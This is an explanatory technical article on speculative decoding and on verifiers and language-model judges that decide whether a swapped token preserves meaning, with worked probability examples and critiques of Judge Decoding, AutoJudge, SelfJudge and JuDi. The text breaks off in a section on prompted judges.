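# Can language-model judges tell meaning-preserving edits from meaning-changing ones?

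## Swapped tokens, and what it means for one to preserve meaning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the system picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text. Often several tokens would work equally well, as when a sentence can open with either "It's" or "It is". At other points the meaning depends on a single token, such as the 4 in "dogs have 4 legs" or the "==" (is equal to) in a line of code, where replacing it with "!=" (is not equal to) reverses the condition.

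A swap replaces one token in a response with another. Some systems now use a language model, or a small classifier built on top of one, to decide whether a swap preserves the meaning of the response. Most do this to speed up speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large model checks it. The checking goes faster when the system keeps harmless departures from the large model's wording. The same question arises whenever someone asks a model whether two nearly identical texts mean the same thing.

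### Exact speculative decoding

Large models are slow because they need one full run per token. Checking several tokens in one run takes hardly any longer, since the hardware spends most of each run moving the model's weights through memory. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, turned this into an algorithm with two models. The target model is the large one, whose output the system has to preserve. The draft model is smaller and faster. One round goes like this:

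1. The draft model writes a handful of tokens.
2. The target model processes all of them in a single parallel run, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The algorithm goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts or rejects each one. At the first rejection it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement.
4. If it has accepted the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target model's distribution.

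Each round therefore produces at least one token, and at most one more than the draft model wrote.

The rule in step 3 compares *p*(x), the probability that the target model gives to token x, with *q*(x), the probability that the draft model gave it. The algorithm accepts x with probability min(1, *p*(x)/*q*(x)), so it always accepts a token that the target model finds at least as probable as the draft model did, and accepts other tokens only some of the time. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from a residual distribution, which is max(0, *p*(x) − *q*(x)) rescaled to add up to one.

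Suppose the response so far is "It", and the next token can only be " is" or "'s". The target model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. When the draft model proposes " is", the algorithm always accepts. When it proposes "'s", the algorithm accepts with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so it outputs "'s" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the target model. When the algorithm rejects "'s", it draws from the residual, which here contains only " is". This adds 0.3 to the 0.4 from accepted " is" proposals, for a total of 0.7.

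This method outputs each token x with probability *p*(x), whatever the two distributions are. The probability that x is proposed and accepted is *q*(x) · min(1, *p*(x)/*q*(x)), which equals min(*p*(x), *q*(x)). The residual is divided by its sum over all tokens, which equals the total probability of a rejection. Multiplying by the rejection probability therefore cancels the division, and x is output as a replacement with probability *p*(x) − min(*p*(x), *q*(x)). The acceptance and replacement probabilities add up to *p*(x).

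Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, arrived at the same method independently. (Their paper reverses the letters, using *q* for the target model.) They measured speedups of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion parameters. Their guarantee holds for the distribution, "within hardware numerics", which means that over many runs the system produces each response about as often as the target model would alone. The text may differ on any one run, and even when the system always takes the most probable token, one rounding difference can make two responses diverge.

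### Why the exact rule rejects harmless wording

The acceptance rule, min(1, *p*/*q*), does not measure meaning. In the example above, the algorithm rejects a good "'s" half the times the draft model offers it, and discards every drafted token after it. At temperature zero, where the system always takes the target model's most probable token, it rejects "'s" every time. *SelfJudge* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "It's a strong instrument" being rejected because the target model would have written "It is a strong instrument". *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "6+1=7" and "6 plus 1 equals 7".

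*Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens by using drafts that ought to be good. GPT-4o wrote full answers to chat questions, grade-school maths problems and programming tasks, and Llama-3.1-405B, applying the temperature-zero version of the rule, accepted roughly two tokens before the first rejection. When the 405B model drafted for a much weaker 8B target model, slightly fewer tokens were accepted than in the usual arrangement. The rule also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in Wikipedia abstracts written by people. The GPT-4o test counts only up to the first mismatch, because a closed model cannot take part in the full procedure, so it gives little evidence about how much of the remaining answer was sound. It does show that better drafts do not lead to longer runs of accepted tokens.

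The problem is worst where the target model is uncertain. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "random rejection" for rejections unrelated to the candidate's quality, and proposes a tolerance that varies with the target model's uncertainty. That helps with speed, but uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a swap preserves meaning, because a model may be uncertain among 4, 5 and 6, which mean different things, as well as among "so", "thus" and "hence".

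Relaxing the rule lets more drafted tokens through, so each run of the target model yields more tokens. Leviathan and colleagues show that, if acceptances are independent (a simplification), a run yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average, where α is the average acceptance probability and γ is the number of drafted tokens. That comes to 3.69 tokens with α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, and 6.86 with α = 0.9 and ten drafted tokens.

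### Verifiers and their two kinds of error

A verifier is any language-model component that accepts or rejects a swap. In relaxed speculative decoding, the system usually keeps a drafted token if either the verifier or the exact rule accepts it. Judge Decoding trains its verifier on mistakes that people marked, AutoJudge on whether a swap changes the final answer, and SelfJudge on the target model's probabilities. Elsewhere, the verifier may be a prompted judge, meaning a language model asked in a prompt whether two texts mean the same thing.

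Any verifier can make two kinds of error: accepting a swap that changes the meaning (a false acceptance) or rejecting one that preserves it (a false rejection). In speculative decoding, a false acceptance is worse, because the changed token stays in the response and everything written afterwards builds on it. A false rejection at worst loses time, because the system falls back on the exact rule.

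Here are the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for 1,000 swaps:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Swap preserves meaning | Correct acceptance: 810 | False rejection: 90 |
| Swap changes meaning | False acceptance: 20 | Correct rejection: 80 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of meaning-changing swaps that the verifier accepts, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted swaps that change meaning, which is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%. The second figure is low mainly because harmless swaps are so common in this batch, and it would rise in a batch with a higher proportion of meaning-changing swaps even if the verifier behaved the same way.

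### Five standards of sameness

Filling in the rows of that table requires deciding which swaps change the meaning. This is the first decision in any audit, and it differs across the published systems.

The strictest choice is the distribution standard, which requires the system's output to follow the target model's distribution. Exact speculative decoding meets it. The standard applies to a whole procedure, since a single swap doesn't reveal a distribution. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) analyzes how adding a verifier affects that distribution. When the draft model overrates a token, the token appears with the target model's probability *p*(x) if the verifier rejects it, as the standard requires, but with the draft model's probability *q*(x) if the verifier accepts it. Accepting it also lowers the probabilities of tokens that the draft model underrates. In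 the "It's" example, a verifier that always accepts "'s" raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The relaxed systems therefore fail this standard by design, and Bachmann and colleagues openly give up the guarantee. That need not make the answers worse. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that an AutoJudge verifier scored above the exact baseline over a wide range of settings, although its results on other benchmarks were less steady.

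Under the correctness standard, a swap is acceptable if a human still finds the text correct. Bachmann and colleagues built 500 sets of a question, a correct answer and a wrong answer, and marked by hand where each wrong answer went wrong. They counted every token of a correct answer as acceptable, whichever model had written it, along with the tokens of a wrong answer up to the mistake. This standard compares the text with the facts, not with the target model's own response, so it accepts a draft that solves the problem by another valid route. It also accepts a swap that replaces one true statement with a different true statement, which many people would call a change of meaning. Sun and colleagues object that annotators draw on knowledge the target model may lack, and that they mark every token after the first mistake as wrong. In one example, only "Portugal" and "Poland" are wrong, but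 all the tokens after "Portugal" are marked wrong too.

*AutoJudge* (Garipov, Velikonivtsev et al., 2025) replaces human judgement with a final-answer standard, under which a swap is unimportant if the response still ends in an equivalent answer. In maths, the answer is whatever follows "the final answer is", and 1.5 is equivalent to 3/2. In code, it is the test system's report, so two programs with different variable names can be equivalent. The procedure starts with the target model's response and finds the first position where the draft model would have written a different token. It inserts the draft model's token, has the target model rewrite everything after it, and compares the answers. If they are equivalent, it keeps the draft model's token and continues the search from the new response; otherwise, it restores the original token. In a problem about the legs of two dogs and a chicken,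 replacing "*" with "times" did not change the answer, but replacing the 4 in "2 dogs have 4 legs each" with a 2 did.

This standard is useful because a program can apply it, but it is lenient. Garipov and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a capable target model can detect and correct even significant errors after a swap, and that the answer fails only when several errors accumulate. This is why the search proceeds step by step, keeping earlier swaps in place while it tests later ones. The standard also compares the new answer only with the model's original one, so a swap that preserves a wrong answer passes. The labels are noisy too. When Sun and colleagues, who propose a rival method that needs no such labels, reran the labelling, only 25.4% of tokens kept a consistent label over four trials. Anyone who uses this procedure to produce reference labels for checking a verifier should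 regenerate the answer several times per swap and report how often the runs agree.

Yoon and colleagues want a standard that also works for summaries and open questions, where there is no answer to extract. Their likelihood standard asks whether the target model finds the swapped text about as probable as the original. Call the original token y and the replacement z. The score is a sum of two differences:

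score = [log P(z | text before) − log P(y | text before)] + [log P(text after | text before, z) − log P(text after | text before, y)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much less natural the new token is at that point. The right-hand bracket measures how well the rest of the original response, in practice the next 20 tokens, still follows from the new token. In the "It's" example, the left-hand bracket is log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. If "a strong instrument" is equally probable after either form, the right-hand bracket is zero and the score stays at −0.85. If the swap made the following text a thousand times less probable, the score would fall by a further 6.9. A swap passes when its score exceeds a cutoff. Yoon and colleagues set that cutoff using maths swaps that had failed the final-answer standard, so the two standards are not fully independent. The score measures plausibility, so a rare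 synonym can score lower because it is rare, and a changed fact can score well if the next 20 tokens fit both versions.

Under the same-meaning standard, a swap preserves meaning if a reader who sees both texts says they mean the same. Unlike the correctness standard, it compares the texts with each other, so a swap that repairs an error in the original fails. Human readers are expensive, so researchers often use a prompted language model instead. Yoon and colleagues did this for one of their baselines, in which a model labels the original and altered responses as the same or different. Model judges need to be checked against human judgements, but researchers tend to skip this step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed papers on uncertainty in language generation, a neighbouring field that also relies on automated judges of correctness. Of the 61 papers that used such a judge,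 14 had validated it against human judgements.

AutoJudge's verifier learns to accept tokens with a different meaning as long as the answer doesn't change. Yoon and colleagues consider this a flaw, but Garipov and colleagues intended it, because they set out to find which tokens matter for the task. No experiment will settle this dispute, because the two groups have different goals.

### Whether the rest of the text may adapt

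Two of these standards make different assumptions about the text after the swap. The likelihood standard uses a fixed continuation, which leaves the later text unchanged. The final-answer standard, as Garipov and colleagues apply it, uses a regenerated continuation, which the model writes from the swapped token onward, so the later text can adjust to the swap.

The adjustments can be drastic. When Bachmann and colleagues forced Llama-405B to begin with "The capital of France is Berlin", the model continued with "just kidding, it's actually Paris". The final answer is therefore correct if the continuation is regenerated, but a fixed continuation leaves the claim about Berlin uncorrected.

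In real use, once the system has accepted a token, the model generates all later text after reading that token. An auditor therefore needs regenerated text to estimate the harm a verifier does in use. But the result then mixes the effect of the swap with the target model's skill at recovering from it and the randomness of a new generation. A fixed continuation isolates the swapped token, so it better tests whether a verifier recognises a change of meaning at all. It also takes far less compute, because the model only has to score existing text. On the same type of hardware, Yoon and colleagues labelled 69,432 swaps in 8 hours with fixed continuations, while AutoJudge's regeneration took 82 hours for 14,896.

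The final-answer standard makes no sense for a written maths solution if the text after the swap stays fixed. The final answer is part of that text, so it cannot change, and any earlier swap counts as preserving meaning, even one that says a dog has two legs. Code doesn't have this problem, because running the program shows the effect of the swap even when the rest of the code is unchanged.

### One swap under all five standards

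The swap from "==" to "!=" shows how far the standards can part. It is a real case: a published list of swaps that SelfJudge often accepted in code includes it three times. Take a small function in which the target model wrote:

```python
def parity(n):
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return "even"
    else:
        return "odd"
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2, so the function returns "even" for even numbers. Now let the draft model propose "!=" in place of "==". With a fixed continuation, the branches stay as they were:

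```python
def parity(n):
    if n % 2 != 0:
        return "even"
    else:
        return "odd"
```

This version is wrong for every whole number. With a regenerated continuation, the model may notice the new condition and exchange the branches:

```python
def parity(n):
    if n % 2 != 0:
        return "odd"
    else:
        return "even"
```

This one behaves exactly like the original.

Under the distribution standard, the branches don't matter. Suppose the target model gives "!=" a probability of 0.1 at this position and the draft model gives it 0.4. The exact rule accepts a proposed "!=" a quarter of the time, which reduces its probability in the output to the correct 0.1. A verifier that always accepts it leaves that probability at 0.4. This fails the standard whichever program results, even though the target model would sometimes have written "!=" itself.

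A human who checks for correctness rejects the version with fixed branches and approves the one with exchanged branches. The final-answer standard gives the same two verdicts, provided the tests call the function. But if the original program already crashed because of an error elsewhere, it also crashes after the swap, so the two test reports match and the swap counts as unimportant even if it changes what the code means. An auditor who labels failing programs along with passing ones will often see this with a weak model. In Yoon and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B with exact speculative decoding solved 8.6% of the problems in the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark.

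The likelihood standard should reject the swap, since `return "even"` is improbable after `n % 2 != 0`. But it gives the same verdict whether or not the model would have exchanged the branches, because the score uses the original ones. It could also wrongly accept the swap if each branch began with 20 tokens of comments or logging, because the contradiction would then fall outside the window.

A reader comparing the two functions would say that their meanings differ if the branches are fixed, but probably that they match if the branches are exchanged. If the same reader saw only the line containing the condition, they would say the meanings differ in both cases, because "n is even" and "n is odd" are different claims. The same-meaning standard therefore also needs a stated unit of comparison, such as a line or a whole function.

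| Standard | Branches left as they were | Branches exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Fails | Fails |
| Correctness | Fails | Passes |
| Final answer | Fails, if the tests reach the function | Passes |
| Likelihood | Should fail | Should fail; the score ignores the new branches |
| Same meaning | Fails | Passes for the whole function, fails for the line alone |

The verifier inside a speculative decoder has the further difficulty that it must judge the token from the text up to and including "!=", without access to either branch. Under the correctness and final-answer standards, the right verdict depends on the text that follows, so the verifier is in effect predicting what the model will write next.

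The standard should depend on who uses the output. The final-answer standard suits a pipeline that uses only the final number. A tutoring product needs correctness or sameness of meaning, because its users read every line of the working. A researcher who samples from a model to study its behaviour needs the distribution standard, and so should not relax the rule at all.

Suppose an auditor collects 50 swaps from "==" to "!=". The model exchanges the branches after 40 of them and leaves them in place after the other 10. The verifier accepts 20 of the swaps, 19 from the larger group and 1 from the smaller. Ten of the 50 swaps changed the meaning by the final-answer standard, and the verifier accepted 1 of those, a false-acceptance rate of 10%. All 50 changed the meaning by the likelihood standard, and the verifier accepted 20, a rate of 40%, so a reader can't interpret either rate without knowing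 which standard was used.

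## Verifiers that read the model's internal signals

A verifier inside a speculative decoder has to add almost no computation, because its only purpose is to reduce how often the target model runs. Bachmann and colleagues ruled out prompting a large model to judge the draft. Judging prompts are long, the model often has to reason before it answers, and these judges rate complete answers, while a decoder has to rate fragments that may stop mid-sentence. The four verifiers in this section instead use numbers the models already compute while drafting and checking.

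These verifiers read the model's probabilities and hidden states. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that position, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-405B, each hidden state has 16,384 numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute its probabilities for the next token.

| Verifier | What it reads | Source of its training labels | When it accepts a token |
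|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Decoding | Target model's last hidden state | Mistakes that people marked | Score for "correct" is above 0.5 |
| AutoJudge | Hidden states | Whether the final answer survives the swap | Score for "important" is below a threshold |
| SelfJudge | Target model's hidden state | The target model's own likelihoods | Score for "acceptable" is above a threshold |
| JuDi | Both models' next-token probabilities | None, as it needs no training | Divergence between the models is below a threshold |

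All four also keep any token that the exact rule accepts.

### Judge Decoding

The exact rule uses the probability of the drafted token, which the target model computes before processing that token. Judge Decoding uses the hidden state one step later, at the drafted token itself. The idea comes from the self-correction in the "just kidding, it's actually Paris" example. If a model tends to correct itself right after a wrong token, the hidden state from which it predicts the next token should contain some trace of the error. The target model produces these states for the whole draft in its single parallel run.

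Bachmann and colleagues marked the mistakes in 500 sets of answers by hand because they had found language models too imprecise for the job. The sets came to about 30,000 labelled tokens. The researchers wrote some of the questions and took the others from two public datasets, Alpaca and ARC. The answers came from Mistral-Large-2, Llama-8B and Llama-405B.

The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. For Llama-405B, it has about 16,400 weights. Training them took less than an hour and a half and left the target model unchanged. Larger classifiers did no better. Hidden states from the deeper layers all worked about equally well, and those from shallow layers were clearly worse.

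The data contain roughly 20 acceptable tokens for every wrong one, so a classifier that accepted everything would be right about 95% of the time. To prevent this, the training gives wrong tokens extra weight. If the weight were 20 (an invented figure), an ideal classifier would give a token a score of *c*/(*c* + 20(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the true probability that the token is correct. The score would reach the default threshold of 0.5 only when *c* was at least 20/21, or about 95%. The threshold is therefore much stricter than it looks, and the score is not the probability that a token is correct.

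In the main benchmark runs, the draft model generated 25 tokens at a time. The decoder keeps every token before the first one that both the exact rule and the classifier reject, and replaces that rejected token with the target model's token.

Including the exact rule prevents wasted work, because the classifier sometimes rejects a token that is the target model's first choice, and the target model would then just write the same token again. With the exact rule included, the classifier affects the outcome only where that rule rejects a token, so an audit that averages over all tokens will mostly measure the exact rule.

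Another problem is that the labels mark every token after a mistake as wrong, so the classifier can learn to recognise both the token that makes an error and the text that follows it. If the classifier accepts the wrong token during decoding and rejects the next one, the decoder discards the rejected token but keeps the error.

The classifier also depends heavily on its training examples. When Bachmann and colleagues retrained it without any coding examples, accuracy on a coding benchmark fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, still above the draft model's 71.3%. They advise against small target models, whose hidden states give less accurate judgements. They also warn that the classifier could accept unsafe text from the draft model that the target model would never have written, a risk they did not investigate thoroughly.

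### AutoJudge

AutoJudge keeps the linear classifier but replaces the human annotators with the swap-and-regenerate search described earlier. Finding the positions where the two models differ takes little compute, because one parallel run of the draft model gives its top prediction at every position of a response.

Garipov and colleagues want the smallest set of tokens that the target model has to write itself, but finding it is infeasible because each swap changes the text after it, and therefore which later positions differ. Even if those positions were fixed, a response with 30 differing positions would have more than a billion combinations of swaps. The search instead makes a single pass, which takes one regeneration per differing position.

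The classifier can learn from these labels to accept a word that doesn't fit the original sentence. In the problem about two dogs and a chicken, the target model wrote "let's add the legs together", and the search found that "of" could replace "together". Changing only that word produces nonsense, but the target model can continue from "of" with something like "of the dogs and the chicken", so the classifier learns to accept "of" here.

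The classifier's score runs in the opposite direction from Judge Decoding's. A high score marks a token as important, so the decoder accepts tokens that score *below* the threshold, and raising the threshold makes the verifier more lenient. In *Introducing AutoJudge*, Together AI, which employs one of the method's developers, recommends thresholds with a recall of at least 90%, tuned for each task. Recall here is the share of important tokens that the classifier catches, so the false-acceptance rate under the final-answer standard is at most 10%, though this figure is unstable because the labels are.

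The choice of training problems matters too. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* varied the training mix from 90% maths and 10% code to the reverse. The classifier trained mostly on maths scored higher on every benchmark, including the coding one (76.7% against 57.9%). The paper attributes this to the quality of the training labels. But at the same thresholds, the classifier trained mostly on code also accepted more tokens per check on the coding benchmark (8.3 against 5.8), so some of its lower score may come from accepting tokens more readily. A comparison at equal accepted length would be fairer.

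### SelfJudge's score

Yoon and colleagues derive SelfJudge's likelihood score from a natural question: given the text on both sides of a gap, how much less probable is the replacement token z than the original token y? A model that reads from left to right cannot answer this directly, because it can't condition on text that comes later. The rules of probability turn the question into ones that it can answer:

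P(z | before, after) = P(before) · P(z | before) · P(after | before, z) / P(before, after)

The same equation holds for y. P(before) and P(before, after) are identical in both, so they cancel when one equation is divided by the other. Taking logarithms leaves the score given earlier, here with its two brackets written as ratios:

score = log [P(z | before) / P(y | before)] + log [P(after | before, z) / P(after | before, y)]

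The second term is a log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the later text favours one token over the other. The target model computes it by processing the response with the replacement in place.

Here is the score for two swaps, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms. The first replaces "Therefore" with "Hence" at the start of a sentence in a maths solution. The second replaces "March" with "May" in "The bridge opened in March and now carries cars, trains and pedestrians across the harbour".

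| | "Therefore" → "Hence" | "March" → "May" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the replacement | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| First term (log of their ratio) | −3.00 | −0.29 |
| Log-likelihood of next 20 tokens after the original | −18.0 | −31.0 |
| Log-likelihood of next 20 tokens after the replacement | −18.2 | −31.1 |
| Second term (change in log-likelihood) | −0.2 | −0.1 |
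| Score | −3.20 | −0.39 |

The rare synonym scores far lower than the changed month, so any cutoff that accepts "Hence" also accepts "May". If the sentence had continued "just in time for the first day of spring", the second term would probably have detected the change.

The second term is also a sum over 20 tokens, so small effects add up. If a change of tone makes each of the next 20 tokens 10% less probable, the score drops by 2.1.

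Yoon and colleagues support the use of later text with a theorem that knowing the later text reduces uncertainty about a token if that text carries any information about the token. This is true, but it concerns uncertainty about which exact token the target model wrote, not about which other tokens would have meant the same. Their experiment is better evidence. Accuracy was highest when the score included 20 later tokens and lowest when it included none.

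### What the deployed classifier has to work with

Yoon and colleagues used the score only to produce training labels. They computed it for swaps in responses to 1,220 prompts, drawn from maths problems, coding problems and a general instruction dataset called Dolly15k. They then trained a single logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one in Judge Decoding, to predict the labels from hidden states.

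That classifier never has access to the later tokens. Even when they are processed in the same parallel run, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The classifier's mistakes therefore come from either predicting the label wrongly or correctly predicting a wrong label, as it would for "May".

On grade-school maths problems, the decoder kept about 2 tokens per check with the classifier alone, 9 with the exact rule alone and 11 with both. Yoon and colleagues attribute the classifier's weak result to a threshold chosen to avoid accepting bad tokens. The training labels may also contribute, because they cover only positions where the two models differ. The models agree on most tokens in a draft, so the classifier was not trained on such tokens and its predictions for them deserve little weight.

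### The problem with SelfJudge's cutoff

Yoon and colleagues turn scores into labels with a cutoff τ, counting a swap as acceptable if it scores above τ. They set τ using 100 maths questions for which AutoJudge's procedure had already identified the swaps that change the final answer. As printed, τ is the 0.1 quantile of those swaps' scores. They say this is meant to make SelfJudge reject every token that AutoJudge rejects.

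The printed rule does the reverse. The 0.1 quantile is the value that 10% of the scores fall below, so about 90% of the answer-changing swaps score above it, and the rule labels them acceptable. For example, if ten answer-changing swaps score −12, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, the 0.1 quantile lies between −12 and −9, and nine of the ten pass. To reject nine of them, τ would have to lie between −2 and −1, at the 0.9 quantile, and it would have to be at least −1 to reject all ten, as the stated aim requires.

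This could have happened in several ways. The number could be a misprint for 0.9. The code could reverse the score's sign, so that high values mean more damage and the 0.1 quantile is the right choice. Or the researchers could have used the rule as printed and described its effect wrongly.

The published label counts don't seem to fit the printed rule. Under that rule, about 90% of answer-changing maths swaps would have passed. Harmless swaps should generally score higher, so even more of them should have passed, and more than 90% of all labels should have been acceptable. For the Llama models, Yoon and colleagues report a count of 42,253 out of 69,432 labels, or 61%. The column heading, "Label Rate", doesn't make clear whether this counts acceptable or unacceptable swaps, so the acceptable share is either 61% or 39%, both far below 90%. The proportion is almost the same for the Qwen models.

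This suggests that the actual rule was stricter than the printed one, but doesn't prove it, because the cutoff came from maths alone, while the labels also cover code and general instructions, where scores may be lower. Settling the question would require the source code or a corrected version of the paper. Anyone who builds SelfJudge from the published description should check what share of known answer-changing swaps score above τ before training on the labels. If the share is near 90%, the classifier will learn to accept the swaps it is supposed to reject.

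### JuDi

JuDi has no classifier. Sun and colleagues measure how much the two models disagree at a position and accept the drafted token if the disagreement is small. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where *p* is the target model's probability for each token and *q* is the draft model's:

KL = Σ *p*(x) · log [*p*(x)/*q*(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the earlier example with "It is" and "It's", it is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. Sun and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 with the smaller pair of Llama models, and all but the strictest of these would accept "It's".

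JuDi makes an exception when the target model gives any token a probability above 0.9, and then accepts the draft only if it matches that token. This safeguard rarely changes the outcome. If the draft model ranks a different token highest, it can give the target model's top token a probability of at most 0.5, so the divergence is at least 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At any threshold below that, JuDi would reject the token anyway. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the safeguard never came into play at a threshold of 0.3 and affected just under 5% of decisions at 0.8.

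They also tried averaging the divergence over each reasoning step and accepting or rejecting the step as a unit, which lowered accuracy. Averaging hides the tokens that matter. If one token in a 20-token step has a divergence of 3 and the others have 0.05, the average is about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept the whole step, including the high-divergence token.

### Does the learned score measure disagreement?

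Sun and colleagues make the broader claim that what AutoJudge's classifier learns from its compute-intensive labels is mostly how to detect disagreement between the models. As part of their evidence, they sorted tokens from grade-school maths problems into ten groups by AutoJudge score and found that the average KL divergence rose steadily with the score. Each model's own uncertainty showed no such pattern. Both the score and the divergence were high in one case where the draft model computed a walking time as 4/4 instead of 4/1, and both were low in another where the models differed only in capitalisation. This is good evidence that the two measures are related, but it doesn't show that they would lead to the same decision on a particular swap, because group averages can rise steadily even when individual tokens vary widely.

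They also offer a theorem. It builds on a quantity that compares the two models' preferences between a pair of tokens, i and j:

Δ(i, j) = log [*p*(i)/*p*(j)] − log [*q*(i)/*q*(j)]

If both models prefer i to j by the same factor, Δ is zero. For "It is" and "It's", it is log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.4/0.6), or about 1.25. The theorem has two parts. When the models are close, the KL divergence is approximately a weighted sum of the *squares* of these differences over all pairs of tokens:

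KL ≈ ¼ Σ Σ *q*(i) · *q*(j) · Δ(i, j)²

A linear classifier that reads the hidden states of both models can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the differences, plus a constant. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two methods rely on the same signal but combine it differently.

The approximation is accurate for small disagreements but inaccurate for large ones. In the "It is" example, it gives 0.188, and the exact value is 0.184. But if the target model gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and "2" a probability of 0.01, and the draft model reverses them, the approximation gives 0.42, and the exact divergence is 4.5. Sun and colleagues argue that large differences can be ignored because the decoder rejects those tokens, but a verifier has to detect those tokens in order to reject them.

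The result about classifiers is correct, but it doesn't show what AutoJudge's classifier learned. Any linear classifier can be written in terms of disagreement, because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden states and so has enough pairs of tokens to build any set of weights. This includes a classifier with random weights, one trained to detect French, and one that ignores the draft model's hidden state completely.

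Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the classifier learned something besides disagreement. When they tested a classifier trained on grade-school maths on harder maths and general knowledge questions, its accuracy clearly dropped, while the KL rule stayed about as accurate. A classifier that only measured disagreement should have transferred as well as the KL rule. The classifier may also have learned something useful about grade-school maths, or just a quirk of the training data, and these experiments don't show which.

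### When disagreement and meaning come apart

The theorem is too weak to rule out the practical worry that these verifiers detect disagreement between models rather than changes in meaning. JuDi certainly detects only disagreement, and the trained classifiers may do so to some degree. Models can disagree when an edit preserves meaning and agree when it changes meaning.

JuDi can reject a harmless swap when the two models differ strongly in style. If the target model almost always writes "It is" and the draft model almost always writes "It's", the divergence is large and JuDi rejects the swap, which only slows decoding.

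The opposite case, in which JuDi accepts a change in meaning, is worse. In the bridge example, if the draft model swaps the target model's probabilities for the two months, giving 0.30 to "March" and 0.40 to "May", and matches it on everything else, the divergence is only 0.03. At temperature zero, the target model would write "March" and the draft model proposes "May". JuDi accepts the wrong month at any of the thresholds above because the two models have similar uncertainty about it.

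JuDi also can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones at the same position, apart from its safeguard for confident predictions. It compares whole distributions, so it accepts or rejects alike every token that the draft model might propose there. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* notes this problem in Fuzzy Speculative Decoding, an earlier method that also compares whole distributions. Judge Decoding at least uses a hidden state that the proposed token has influenced.

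The best reply to this worry is that a speculative decoder is supposed to reproduce the target model, and a target model that gives "May" a probability of 0.30 would write "May" in three runs out of ten. Sun and colleagues argue similarly that accepting tokens on which the models agree is the intended behaviour. For sampled text, Pinsker's inequality makes the argument precise. Replacing the target model's distribution with the draft model's changes the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2). In the bridge example the limit is 0.12, and the actual change for each month is 0.10. A low divergence therefore limits harm, but only in the sense of departure from the target model's distribution.

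The reply is weaker in two common situations. At temperature zero, the target model would have written "March" every time, so "May" is a change in every run. The guarantee also loosens quickly as the threshold rises, so that the probability of an outcome can change by up to 0.39 at a threshold of 0.3 and by up to 0.67 at 0.9. The reply also fails under the same-meaning standard, because a reader who compares the two sentences will see that they give different months for the bridge's opening.

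Sun and colleagues add that trained verifiers cannot catch errors that both models share, because their labels come only from positions where the models differ. This is true of AutoJudge, but Judge Decoding's annotators marked mistakes wherever they found them, including in answers written by Llama-405B itself. Its classifier could in principle flag a mistake that both models would make, but the flag would not change the output. The decoder keeps any token that the exact rule accepts, and at temperature zero that rule accepts every token that both models choose.

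## Judges that are asked in words

A prompted judge is far too slow to run inside a decoder. But developers can use one beforehand to label swaps for training a small classifier, and auditors can use one afterwards to check swaps the decoder accepted. Unlike the classifier, the judge can use the text after the swap.

### What the judge sees and how it answers

A judge given both complete responses can detect when a later sentence contradicts the new token. But it has to find one changed token among several hundred, and it may judge whether the responses are broadly similar instead of whether the swap changed the meaning. Suppose a 300-word history of a bridge now gives the opening month as May instead of March. A model asked whether the two histories mean the same thing could reasonably answer yes, because they tell almost the same story. Given only the sentence with the month, it should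 answer no. Showing only a window around the swap focuses the judge on the edit, but it hides the rest of the response, such as a later paragraph about the opening ceremony in March.

A program can find and mark the changed words so that the judge doesn't have to search for them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*. A word-level attack replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its prediction, such as from "positive review" to "negative review". The attack only counts as a success if the text still means the same to a reader. The researchers put the changed words in double square brackets and asked GPT-4 for a short analysis and a score from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). GPT-4 gave a 1 when "little enthusiasm" became "much enthusiasm".

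Its scores were within one point of the human scores 99% of the time. That is a lenient test, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. A better test is how often each attack succeeded once the altered texts with a changed meaning no longer counted:

| Attack | Claimed success | Success by human verdicts | Success by GPT-4 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
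| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

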